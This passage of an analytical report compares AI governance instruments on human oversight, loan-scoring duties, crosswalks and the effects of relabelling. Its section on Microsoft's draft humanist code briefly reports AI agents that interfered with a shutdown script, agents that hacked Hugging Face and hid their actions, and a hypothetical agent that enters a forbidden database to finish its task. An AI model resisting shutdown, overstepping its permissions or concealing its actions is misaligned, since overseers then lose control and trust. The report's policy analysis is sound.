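| 1. Assess possible harm to people | required (Article 9) | required (A1) | recommended (8.3.5) | absent |
| 2. Check the training data | required (Article 10) | required (A4) | recommended (8.3.4) | absent |
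| 3. Test overall accuracy | required (Article 15) | required (A3, RS1) | absent | absent |
| 4. Compare results between groups | required (Article 13, Annex IV) | required (F1, F2) | absent | absent |
| 5. Log events automatically | required (Article 12) | absent | recommended (5.2) | absent |
| 6. Tell customers about limitations | required (Article 13) | required (T2) | absent | recommended (G2) |
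| 7. Help people interpret a score | required (Articles 13 and 14) | required (T1) | absent | recommended (G11) |
| 8. Provide for human oversight | required (Article 14) | required (A5) | required (7.2.1) | recommended (G8, G9) |
| 9. Design handovers of control | absent | absent | recommended (6.5 to 6.8) | absent |
| 10. Monitor the program after release | required (Article 72) | required (RS3) | absent | recommended (evaluation) |
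| 11. Study users and their working conditions | absent | recommended (RS1.4.1) | absent | required (context of use) |
| 12. Try out early designs with users | absent | absent | absent | required (evaluation) |
| 13. Have an outside body assess the program | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| 14. Declare conformity and register the program | required (Articles 47 and 49) | absent | absent | absent |

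Human oversight is the only item in all four columns. Five items appear in three columns and four appear in two. Three appear in only one column each: the declaration and registration under the AI Act, handovers under TS 8200, and trying out early designs under human-centred design. Microsoft's Standard has no unique item.

Outside assessment is not required under any of the four labels. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring program checks its own compliance, and Microsoft's reviewers work for Microsoft. A borrower would therefore be wrong to assume that an independent body tested the program before the bank used it, unless the firm had chosen to pay for such a test.

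### How the overlap depends on the rows

The overlap between two instruments is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either. The AI Act has ten items and Microsoft's Standard has nine. They share eight, and eleven appear in at least one, so the overlap is 8/11, or 73%.

This figure depends heavily on how finely someone divides the work, so the next table shows it calculated in three other ways. The first splits human oversight into six tasks, which makes 19 rows. The second merges the original 14 rows into five themes: risk and data, testing and user research, transparency (including logs), human control, and checks around and after release. The third keeps the 14 rows but counts only required items.

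| Pair | 14 rows | 19 rows | 5 themes | Required items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Microsoft | 73% | 69% | 100% | 80% |
| Microsoft and human-centred design | 50% | 43% | 80% | 0% |
| AI Act and TS 8200 | 36% | 31% | 60% | 10% |
| AI Act and human-centred design | 33% | 35% | 80% | 0% |
| Microsoft and TS 8200 | 27% | 29% | 60% | 13% |
| TS 8200 and human-centred design | 10% | 8% | 40% | 0% |

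If we compare the labels using only five themes, "trustworthy" and "responsible" look like exact synonyms. The guideline corpora used similarly broad categories, which helps explain why their compilers found so much convergence. Human-centred design shares no required items with the other three labels.

The overlap figures are also sensitive to individual marks. Microsoft's Standard requires teams to define which events they will monitor (RS3.2). Monitoring is hard without logs, but the Standard doesn't explicitly require teams to keep them. Counting RS3.2 as logging would raise the Standard's overlap with the AI Act from 73% to 82%. The marks for TS 8200 on risk and training data are generous, since those two clauses share one page with three others. Without those marks, its overlap with the AI Act would fall from 36% to 18%.

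The ranking of the pairs varies less than the percentages. In all four versions, the AI Act and Microsoft's Standard have the most in common, while TS 8200 and human-centred design have the least or tie for the least. This is evidence against the view that duties follow the type of document, since a binding law and a company's internal policy cover nearly the same work, while two voluntary ISO documents cover almost entirely different work. The reason is probably scope, because the Act and Microsoft's Standard are both meant to cover everything that could go wrong with a product, whereas each ISO document deals with one aspect of it.

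But a document's label doesn't always determine its scope. Microsoft's framework for dangerous capabilities would share very few rows with the company's product standard, even though Microsoft treats both as responsible AI. China's safety framework would fill many more rows than TS 8200 does. The table therefore compares four particular documents, and only indirectly the four labels.

### Human oversight, clause by clause

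All four instruments cover human oversight, but they don't ask for the same work. Under Article 14, the firm must design the loan program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the program's autonomy and the context. The firm can build them into the program or specify them for the bank to carry out. Either way, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate, to do the following:

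- understand what the program can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

The draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, divides this further. The contents list that DIN published in August 2026 has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. In the loan program, each would be a different piece of software:

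| Task | In the loan program | AI Act and draft prEN 18229-3 | Microsoft's goal A5 | TS 8200 | Human-centred design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | an officer decides a case without the score | Article 14(4)(d); 5.7.2 | – | – | G8 |
| Override | an officer replaces a refusal with an approval | Article 14(4)(d); 5.7.3 | A5.2 | – | G9 |
| Reverse | the bank withdraws a refusal it has already sent | Article 14(4)(d); 5.7.4 | – | – | – |
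| Stop | a manager halts all automatic refusals | Article 14(4)(e); 5.7.5 | A5.2 | 5.1, 7.2.1 | – |
| Stay aware of automation bias | officers know that they may trust the score too much | Article 14(4)(b); 5.5.1 | A5.2 | – | – |
| Test oversight with people | officers try to catch wrong scores | 5.5.2, for automation bias | A5.4 to A5.6 | 9.2 | evaluation |

Disregarding a score may require only a form that works when the score field is empty. Reversing a refusal is much harder, because the bank must have kept the application, tell the applicant, and correct any record it has passed to another company. A firm that built only an override button would leave the bank to do all this by hand.

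The draft also has clauses on three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. The bank's automatic refusals happen too fast for anyone to approve them one by one. The firm could send an alert when the refusal rate jumps and have an officer review a sample of refusals the next morning. Other clauses cover how quickly people must react, overload, and what to do when real-time intervention isn't technically feasible. A bank with one officer and 3,000 refusals a day would need all of these clauses.

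Microsoft's goal A5 closely resembles Article 14. Both require that people can interpret the system and override or interrupt it, and both introduce automation bias with the phrase "remain aware of the possible tendency of". Microsoft published its Standard in June 2022. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the European Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned automation bias. Microsoft therefore very probably borrowed the wording, which would explain some of the overlap between "responsible" and "trustworthy" AI.

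Microsoft requires more testing than Article 14 does, though. A team has to define how it will evaluate whether people can carry out each oversight function "in realistic conditions of system use", set release criteria, and then run the evaluation on a near-release version. Article 14 doesn't mention such a test, although the European draft has a clause on testing for automation bias. If the results don't meet the criteria, the Microsoft team only has to agree a plan with its reviewers for managing the gap, so officers could still receive a program that they had failed to oversee in the test.

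The row on automation bias is empty because the controller in TS 8200 may be software. The row on overriding is empty because TS 8200 covers instructions that change the state of the program, and an officer who changes one applicant's result doesn't change that state.

Human-centred designers would start with the officers. They might find that officers have four minutes for each case and that the override button opens a form with eleven compulsory fields. The time limit and the form would be enough to explain why officers rarely press the button, without any psychological theory. Microsoft's Standard includes some of this work, recommending that teams follow the guidelines by Amershi and colleagues and assign user researchers to design the oversight tests. Because these are recommendations, they count in the 50% overlap with human-centred design but are excluded when the tally includes only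 requirements.

### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes of testing. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether a stop button exists. The other is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

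For the loan program, researchers could give officers 200 old applications and plant wrong scores in 20 of them. Three invented officers show what the experiment could reveal:

| Officer | Wrong scores corrected, out of 20 | Correct scores changed for the worse, out of 180 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every score | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Checks the doubtful cases | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Distrusts the program | 18 | 42 | 44 |

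All three officers could have had the same training and the same stop button, so the bank would pass the checklist with any of them. Only the officer who checks the doubtful cases ends up with fewer errors than the program makes alone. The distrustful officer catches the most wrong scores but has the worst result of the three, with more than twice as many errors as the program alone. A firm that counted only the mistakes its overseers caught would therefore choose the distrustful officer.

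Laux and Ruschemeier worry about such overcorrection. If the law names only automation bias, a provider may have an incentive to make people doubt the program, for instance by flooding officers with warnings. The extra errors would harm the bank and the applicants. They accept that legislators might prefer human mistakes to handing decisions to a machine, but the Act doesn't state that preference or mention other biases that affect overseers, such as looking for evidence that confirms a first impression.

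Laux and Ruschemeier see a greater risk that providers will treat the duty to enable awareness of automation bias as a duty to display a notice. The software firm could print "Beware of automation bias" at the top of the screen and claim that the bank's officers are now aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts and standards bodies should read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias. They say its causes include tiredness, workload, training, screen layout, and whether people answer for the outcome. The software firm controls the layout and the instructions, but the bank decides how many cases an officer handles in a day. Article 26 requires the bank to choose competent overseers, but the awareness duty falls on the provider. If the bank doubled its officers' workload, the software firm would still have the most obvious legal duty on automation bias, even though it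 couldn't stop the bank from doing so.

Langer and colleagues point out that an experiment takes expertise and money, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. Small firms would find this particularly hard. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist's results aren't clear enough, which seems sensible for lending. A bank could run the 200-case test once a year at modest cost, but not every week.

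The deeper problem is knowing which scores are wrong. If the program misreads a salary of €3,200 as €320, the error is obvious. But when the bank refuses a borderline applicant, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Researchers can plant clear mistakes and count how many the officers catch, but this reveals little about the difficult cases the officers are employed to judge. Fairness complicates this further, because no program can satisfy all of its several definitions at once.

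Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. This is a strong objection to the current text of Article 14. It applies less to Microsoft's A5, because a team has to write down its metrics before the evaluation. But the team picks the metrics, so it could still choose easy ones.

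The evidence on whether human oversight works is discouraging but indirect. Laux and Ruschemeier report that researchers have demonstrated automation bias in various fields, including aviation, where it is an old problem. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, cite research suggesting that people don't reliably prevent failures, and that human control can be counterproductive when a machine is better at correcting itself. Both are legal analyses that summarise other people's research, and Langer and colleagues wrote a position paper. None of them measured loan officers, so a bank can't use them to estimate how many wrong scores its staff will catch, but they give good reasons to test oversight before relying on it.

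Ho-Dac and Martinez also ask who should decide what oversight means. The Act is democratically adopted and free to read, while technical standards are voluntary, come from private bodies and usually cost money. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, so a refused borrower would have to pay to find out what a well-designed review looks like. In March 2024 the EU's top court ordered access to the full text of standards on toy safety, which Ho-Dac and Martinez describe as a first. A seemingly technical detail, such as the number of refusals an officer must recheck, determines how many people get a second look.

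### When a refused loan counts as safe

The instruments differ most when the program refuses a loan to someone who could easily repay it. In TS 8200's lending example, this is a failure but not an unsafe state, because the program's controls still work, no money has gone to the wrong person, and an officer can intervene.

In terms of fairness, refusing a loan may itself be the harm. Microsoft's goal F2 requires teams to compare the rates at which groups receive loans, so every wrongful refusal affects the result. Article 14 requires a stop procedure that brings the system to "a safe state", but it also includes reducing risks to fundamental rights among the purposes of oversight. If a fault makes the program refuse women more often, an engineer could call that state safe while a lawyer called it discriminatory.

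The difference affects what the firm builds. Suppose the program can't always read proof of income. For safety, the firm makes it block the loan whenever that happens. It fails to read the documents of 4% of employees and 15% of self-employed people, who have less standard paperwork. Among the applicants it can read, it approves 60% of each group:

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
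| Blocked because of unreadable documents | 40 | 150 |
| Approved, at 60% of the rest | 576 | 510 |
| Approval rate | 57.6% | 51.0% |

The safeguard alone creates a gap of 6.6 percentage points. If the bank treated self-employed people as a group at risk and had set a maximum gap of five points, the program would miss this fairness target because the safeguard worked as designed. A developer following TS 8200 would confirm that the program blocks every unreadable application, but more thorough testing would not reduce the gap.

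One solution is to change the safe state so that the program could hold the application and pass it to an officer instead of blocking the loan. This protects the bank's money without refusing anybody, but it needs enough officers, and a delay can also harm an applicant who is about to lose a house purchase. The firm would have to set a time limit for the review and check whether self-employed people wait longer.

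TS 8200 allows this solution because it doesn't specify which consequences are unwanted. If the firm lists unfair refusals among them, a program that produces such refusals is in an unsafe state. The two approaches are compatible, but only if someone on the team thinks of borrowers when writing the list. An engineer who follows the lending example without asking whose consequences count would probably leave borrowers out.

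### What official crosswalks hide

The crosswalks that match NIST's framework on trustworthy AI to other documents are a check on the tally, and suggest much more agreement than the loan table does.

Microsoft provided the crosswalk between NIST's outcomes and ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for responsible AI. Every NIST outcome has at least one match in the standard, but some of the matches are loose. For example, the outcome on evaluating fairness and bias corresponds to two clauses on assessing a system's impact on individuals and on society. A firm could write a thoughtful impact assessment without calculating how often its program refuses women.

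The crosswalk's matches for stopping a system are looser still. NIST asks for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that doesn't perform as intended. The corresponding ISO clauses cover intended use, technical documentation, information for users and the design process. Documentation might describe how to stop a system, but it doesn't provide a working mechanism for doing so. The crosswalk also contains errors, such as titling clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, so a compliance officer should check it against the standard.

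Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with 11 principles. IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is meant partly for developers who want to demonstrate "responsible AI governance practices", so its crosswalk with the American framework links two of the labels. NIST (2023) matches 19 broad categories with AI Verify's clause numbers but doesn't comment on how strong each requirement is. The principle on human agency and oversight appears beside 13 of the 19, so a developer can't work out from the match which task to do.

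Clause numbers also don't show a document's method. NIST (2025), a newer crosswalk for generative AI, describes the American document as suggesting actions and the Singaporean one as using standardised tests. If the suggestion is to manage bias, a bank could follow it by holding a meeting. A standardised test would give the bank a result to compare with last year's.

The comparison with Japan's guidelines for business, whose first principle is "human-centric", is the most useful because it has a column for differences. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* covers 39 topics, and the entry for 33 of them (85%), including fairness and human oversight, is "No differences noted". The equivalent figure for the AI Act and human-centred design in the loan tally is 33%. According to a footnote, however, the phrase means only that the compilers identified no major conceptual differences, and some may exist.

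The American and Japanese documents differ on some of the 33 topics. The companion document, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, records that the American framework defines privacy and explainability, which are both among the topics, while Japan's guidelines define neither. Taking a system out of use is one of the six topics with a stated difference. NIST stresses mechanisms and responsibilities for doing this safely, and Japan stresses telling stakeholders afterwards. If the loan program had to shut down, an American firm would plan how to switch it off without losing applications, whereas a Japanese firm might concentrate on writing to its customers afterwards.

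The terminology crosswalk also helps explain the gap between 85% and 33%. It defines "human-centric" in Japan's guidelines as, at a minimum, not violating human rights guaranteed by the constitution or recognised internationally. That definition does not require a firm to watch a loan officer use a screen. If the fourth column of the loan table had been based on Japan's guidelines instead of ISO's design method, user research would have lost its main source, and the column would have covered fairness, privacy and safety, bringing "human-centred" much closer to "trustworthy".

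Crosswalks also go out of date. Japan's ministries revised their guidelines on 31 March 2026, according to Timewell, a consultancy, about a year and a half after the comparison of concepts. A crosswalk still helps a firm that has done the work under one label find the related clauses under another. But NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page cautions that a listing doesn't imply that either document fully covers the other, so the loan firm would still have to read both texts and check whether its existing test, log or button does what the matching clause requires.

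## When the label or its content changes, do the duties change too?

Comparing an organisation's rules before and after it renames them tests the effect of a label better than the loan table did. Two texts from the same organisation have more in common than the AI Act and Microsoft's Standard, which differ in author and legal force as well as in label. Microsoft, the British government and the White House have each introduced a new name since 2025. Google kept calling its work "responsible" while it rewrote its principles, and the US government wants to cut subjects from NIST's framework for "trustworthy" AI without renaming it.

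### Microsoft's "humanist" AI

Microsoft announced "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own "MAI" models. Suleyman (2025) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that goes far beyond human performance. The humanist kind would always serve people, tend to specialise in fields such as medicine, and have limited autonomy.

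The parts of Suleyman's essay that would affect an engineer are mostly about control, although the name resembles "human-centred" and the essay mentions "a non-negotiable human-centrism". He wants a "subordinate, controllable AI" that developers contain as well as align. Containing a system means securing and controlling it, and aligning it means making it care enough about people not to harm them.

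The essay specified very little for developers. A team building a hiring agent couldn't tell from it how many steps the agent may take without supervision. The essay does say that humanist AI should support human roles and help them grow rather than take them away, which would have large consequences if anyone enforced it. A program that replaces recruiters would fail that test, but the essay doesn't make anyone responsible for applying it.

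The duties came ten months later, on 14 September 2026, when Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* and opened a six-week public consultation. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

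The fullest account of the clauses is Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a consultant's guide for organisations that buy AI. The table compares them with version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard:

| What an MAI model must do under the draft | Closest goal in version 2 of the Standard | Extra work for developers |
|---|---|---|
| never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown | A5 on human oversight; RS2 on failures and remedies | train and test how the model reacts when someone stops it |
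| fail a task if success would meaningfully violate the code | no close match | treat a success that broke the rules as a failure |
| stop at an agreed condition, and restart only with renewed authorisation | no close match | define where autonomous work ends |
| keep its record of actions clear, and hide nothing from human auditors | RS3 on monitoring | test whether the model conceals anything |
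| give no authority by default to text from tools, files, websites or other AI systems | PS2 on security | test the model with planted instructions |
| use minimal system access, and show lasting operations before running them | PS2 on security | restrict permissions and add a preview step |

The draft code's shutdown clause adds to the old duty to let people interrupt a system by requiring a check that the system doesn't resist. Under goal A5, a Microsoft team building a hiring agent checks that recruiters can find and use the pause button. Under the draft code, someone would also have to stop the agent halfway through 5,000 CVs and check that it doesn't disable the button or hand the remaining CVs to another program. TC260's latest framework describes reports of models that interfered with a shutdown script, so the test isn't far-fetched.

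The clause on failing a task could change training even more. Suppose a recruiter asks the agent to fill 20 interview slots by five o'clock. It finds only 12 suitable applicants in the files it may open, and the rest are in a database it has no permission to use. The agent should leave eight slots empty. If engineers reward it during training for every slot it fills, it may learn to get into the database. They would therefore have to mark a run in which it did so as a failure, even if it filled all 20 slots. Hennis also warns that help-desk staff should know about the clause before users start reporting unfinished jobs as faults.

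Some of this work may be less new than it appears in the table. Copilot Cowork, the office agent that Microsoft reviewed under its "responsible" rules, already asks for approval before sending or modifying things. The draft's ban on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons overlaps with Microsoft's framework for dangerous capabilities.

### Whom the humanist code binds

Microsoft now has two documents called a code of conduct, along with the Standard, and each addresses somebody different:

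| Document | Whom it addresses | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Standard | Microsoft's own teams | complete an impact assessment |
| Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* for its online AI services | customers who build applications | detect fraudulent behaviour when people create accounts |
| draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct | MAI models | accept shutdown |

The customer code has the heading "Responsible AI requirements", so the same company uses "responsible" for the duties of two different groups. A customer who knew only the word "responsible" might look for their obligations in the wrong document.

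Managers can't discipline a model, so the people who train and test it would have to do the work in the last row. The draft ranks the code first in the model's priorities, "operators'" policies second and users' preferences third. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products on MAI models, and they take responsibility for using the models appropriately. If the hiring firm built its program on an MAI model, it could restrict what recruiters ask of the program, but it couldn't instruct the model to resist shutdown.

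The code covers MAI models wherever operators deploy them, but not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, includes an MAI model. The code would apply to that model rather than to Copilot as a whole, so a buyer has to ask which model handles each feature.

Microsoft isn't yet using the draft to train its models, so it doesn't bind any of them in practice. The company plans a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. Suleyman said in an interview that Microsoft would train its models on the code after the consultation, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft describes the code as a "north star", not a guarantee of how models perform today. The code's order of priority also leaves legal and contractual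 duties unchanged, so the hiring firm would have the same work to do under the AI Act with or without the code.

Hennis therefore advises buyers to treat the code as evidence about the supplier rather than as a safeguard. That seems right, although the evidence could be quite useful. A hospital can stop an agent in the middle of a task and see what happens, but it can't test whether a model is "humanist".

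### Did the new adjective produce the new duties?

Microsoft could have added the same clauses to its Responsible AI Standard. It still uses that label. It published a *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in 2026, and the metadata of the web page that carries the draft contains the slogan "We make responsible AI to empower people's lives". Like the Chinese institutions that kept "responsible" beside their newer wording, Microsoft has added a new label and kept the old one.

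Recent incidents probably explain more of the draft's content than the adjective does. Suleyman told Reuters that the discussion of safety had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. The clauses against hiding actions and against continuing past an agreed stop are plausible responses to a case like that. However, the draft took five or six months to write, so work on it must have started before the hack.

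The label may have had more influence on the passages on AI's status. BNN Bloomberg quotes the draft's statement that "People matter more than AI". The draft describes Microsoft's AI as "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for models. Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude says it is "deeply uncertain" whether the model could have moral status. Both companies want their models to be safe, but "humanist" fits Microsoft's position much better than Anthropic's.

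Because of this difference, an Anthropic researcher might study whether a model has interests that matter, while a Microsoft developer might train a model not to suggest that it has any. Either task would be hard to predict from the label "safe" or "trustworthy".

### From AI safety to AI security in Britain

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its original programme covered dangerous uses, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, as well as loss of control and harm to society. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

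According to the announcement, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. But Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

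Those statements conflict less than they seem to. The institute had already put much of its testing effort into cyberattacks, dangerous chemistry and biology, and weaknesses in safeguards, so the new name may have changed little for the staff doing those tests. But it was a substantial change for anyone hoping that a government laboratory would examine bias in advanced models.

Developers' legal duties did not change, because the institute isn't a regulator and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. A British employer that uses a biased hiring program can still break the Equality Act, Britain's main law against discrimination. But the employer lost a possible source of evidence. If the institute had tested a model for bias and published the result, the employer could have used that result when choosing a supplier. Now it would have to run the test itself or pay for one.

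The word "security" didn't define the new scope by itself, because a security institute could still study bias, for example in border checks, and a safety institute could ignore it. A company had to read the sentence about bias to find out what had been dropped.

### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

The American case is the closest to pure renaming. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump had complained about the word "artificial" at a summit in July 2025, asking "could we straighten that out?", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*.

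According to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, the order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, and leaves existing laws unchanged. A firm selling its hiring program to a federal agency might have to change the words in a report, but would not have to run another test for bias, keep another log or add another button.

An agency would also have to use the new name for a program that sorts CVs, which makes ordinary software sound far more capable than it is. Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" and the government's "Super Intelligence" therefore refer to very different sets of systems, although both names appeared within a year of each other.

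The mismatch can create clerical work. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey describes a terminology problem for companies' governance programmes. Suppose the hiring firm's policy applies to every "AI system", but an agency's new guidance refers only to "SI". The firm's lawyers would have to record that the terms mean the same thing, and a compliance officer who searched federal websites only for "artificial intelligence" could miss the guidance.

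Even the renaming is incomplete. Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy", but some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Officials are very unlikely to have changed the duties in their rules by adopting a name they don't use consistently.

The order could still have legal effects. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to the timetable in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Lawyers at Wiley also see possible changes to federal legislation, according to the title of their alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*. If Congress replaced the existing definition with one limited to systems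 that outperform people, the hiring program might fall outside laws that now cover it. The firm would then lose duties because of the narrower definition, which Congress could also adopt while keeping the old name.

### Google keeps "responsible" and drops its bans

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The principles set out seven objectives, including fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, and listed applications that Google would not pursue. On 4 February 2025, in a blog post headed "Responsible AI", Google replaced these principles with three broader ones: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

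| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | no weapons, or other technology mainly meant to injure people | no specific ban |
| Surveillance | no surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | no specific ban |
| Harmful technology | none likely to cause overall harm, except where benefits substantially outweigh risks | go ahead where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
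| International law and human rights | no technology whose purpose contravenes them | use oversight, due diligence and feedback to stay in line with them |
| Unfair bias | avoid creating or reinforcing it | avoid it |

The old bans had limits. Google said in 2018 that it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It could also argue about whether a product was mainly meant to injure people. But a reviewer could reject a proposal for missile-guidance software by pointing to one line, without estimating the software's benefits.

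Under the 2025 text, the reviewer would have to weigh those benefits against the foreseeable risks and consider whether the safeguards were adequate. If the project went ahead, engineers would have to design and test it and arrange human oversight. Dropping a ban can therefore increase the work done in the name of responsible AI while weakening the restriction on the company. Counting tasks, as the loan table does, would not show that the restriction had weakened.

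The guideline corpora wouldn't show most of the change in Google's principles either. Hagendorff's sample included Google's 2018 list, and a coder could mark fairness, privacy and safety as present in both that list and the revised one. The clearest loss is in Google's commitments not to build certain things, which aren't among the usual principles.

Google changed its view of military work without adopting a new label. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, defended the revision in the blog post. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on goals that include national security. This argument is about who should have powerful technology, and a reader could accept it without agreeing that a company needs to drop a ban on surveillance that violates international norms.

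### Cutting subjects from "trustworthy" AI

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. It didn't propose to rename the framework or to stop using "trustworthy".

The effect depends on how much NIST deletes. It could remove a few words or everything related to a subject:

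| Subject | Related work for the hiring firm | After a narrow edit | After a broad edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEI | have a diverse team inform decisions about risk; test for harmful bias | the advice on teams goes, and bias testing stays | both go |
| Climate change | assess the environmental impact of training the model | the assessment stays, since it concerns environmental impact in general | the assessment goes |
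| Misinformation | check generated text for false or misleading claims, mainly under the companion profile for generative AI | the checks stay under another name | the checks go |

A narrow edit to NIST's framework would barely reduce the firm's testing, but a broad one would delete "Fair, with harmful bias managed", one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The list would then keep its label but lose much of what distinguishes it from a guide to accuracy and security. The framework is voluntary either way, and American laws against discrimination in hiring would still apply if the outcome on bias were deleted.

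The January 2023 text still stands, and the government still plans to revise it. Other parts of the government's AI work changed sooner. In March 2025, before the plan, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. The new instructions gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

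Alongside the plan, Trump signed an order telling agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office explained how to write these principles into contracts. A supplier may therefore have to document how it avoids political slant in a chatbot's answers, and could lose the contract if it doesn't comply. In NIST's framework, by contrast, managing bias includes checking whether a program treats women worse than men. A developer who saw only the word "unbiased" wouldn't know which kind of bias the government wanted addressed.

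### How much five cases can support

The "Super Intelligence" order shows that a new name doesn't always bring new duties, and Google's revision shows that a label's content can change while the label stays the same. One example is enough to establish each point, but five cases can't show how often either happens, or that the choice of label never matters.

The five cases aren't a random selection either. Journalists write about Google dropping a ban on weapons, but few would report a software firm replacing "responsible" with "trustworthy" in its policy and changing nothing else. Well-known cases therefore probably make changes of wording look more important than they usually are. Two of the five are also unfinished, because Microsoft hasn't trained models on its code and NIST hasn't published its revised framework.

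It is also hard to tell whether a change of label causes a change in duties. The British government changed its priorities and the institute's name in the same announcement, so the name may have followed the priorities. Microsoft introduced its label ten months before the detailed duties, so the label could more plausibly have shaped them, but AI agents became much more capable during those months, which may also explain the duties. A better test would take organisations that changed a label for reasons unrelated to their AI work, such as a merger or a new house style, and compare their release checklists from a year before and a year after the change.

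## Does adopting a label change what developers do?

Two teams can both tick "bias tested" on the same release checklist, even if one spent a week testing its hiring program and the other only took a quick look. Researchers therefore have to study developers as well as documents to find out whether labels and principles change behaviour.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code changes such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals recruited for having at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that the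 company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

Participants then considered 11 situations, and in each they chose between two actions or answered "unsure". One situation resembled a real dispute over self-driving-car code that an engineer had taken home from Waymo. Participants could copy data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code of ethics (41 of 49) chose to stay late, as did 84% of those who hadn't (47 of 56). The researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code of ethics and those who hadn't in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

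This experiment doesn't establish that the code has "no impact", although Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021) cite it for that claim in *Ethics of AI*. With only about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no message. It also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. In other fields, several earlier experiments found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no significant effect.

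The experiment gives even less evidence about detailed standards, because participants didn't have to run a test, write an assessment or satisfy a reviewer, and faced no consequences for ignoring the code. By contrast, a Microsoft team must get its impact assessment approved before development starts, and a company selling in Europe may face a fine. The result is more relevant to firms whose "responsible AI" programme consists only of published principles.

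### What AI teams report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 on people who work on AI in companies. It uses "responsible AI" broadly, for work on fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and related subjects.

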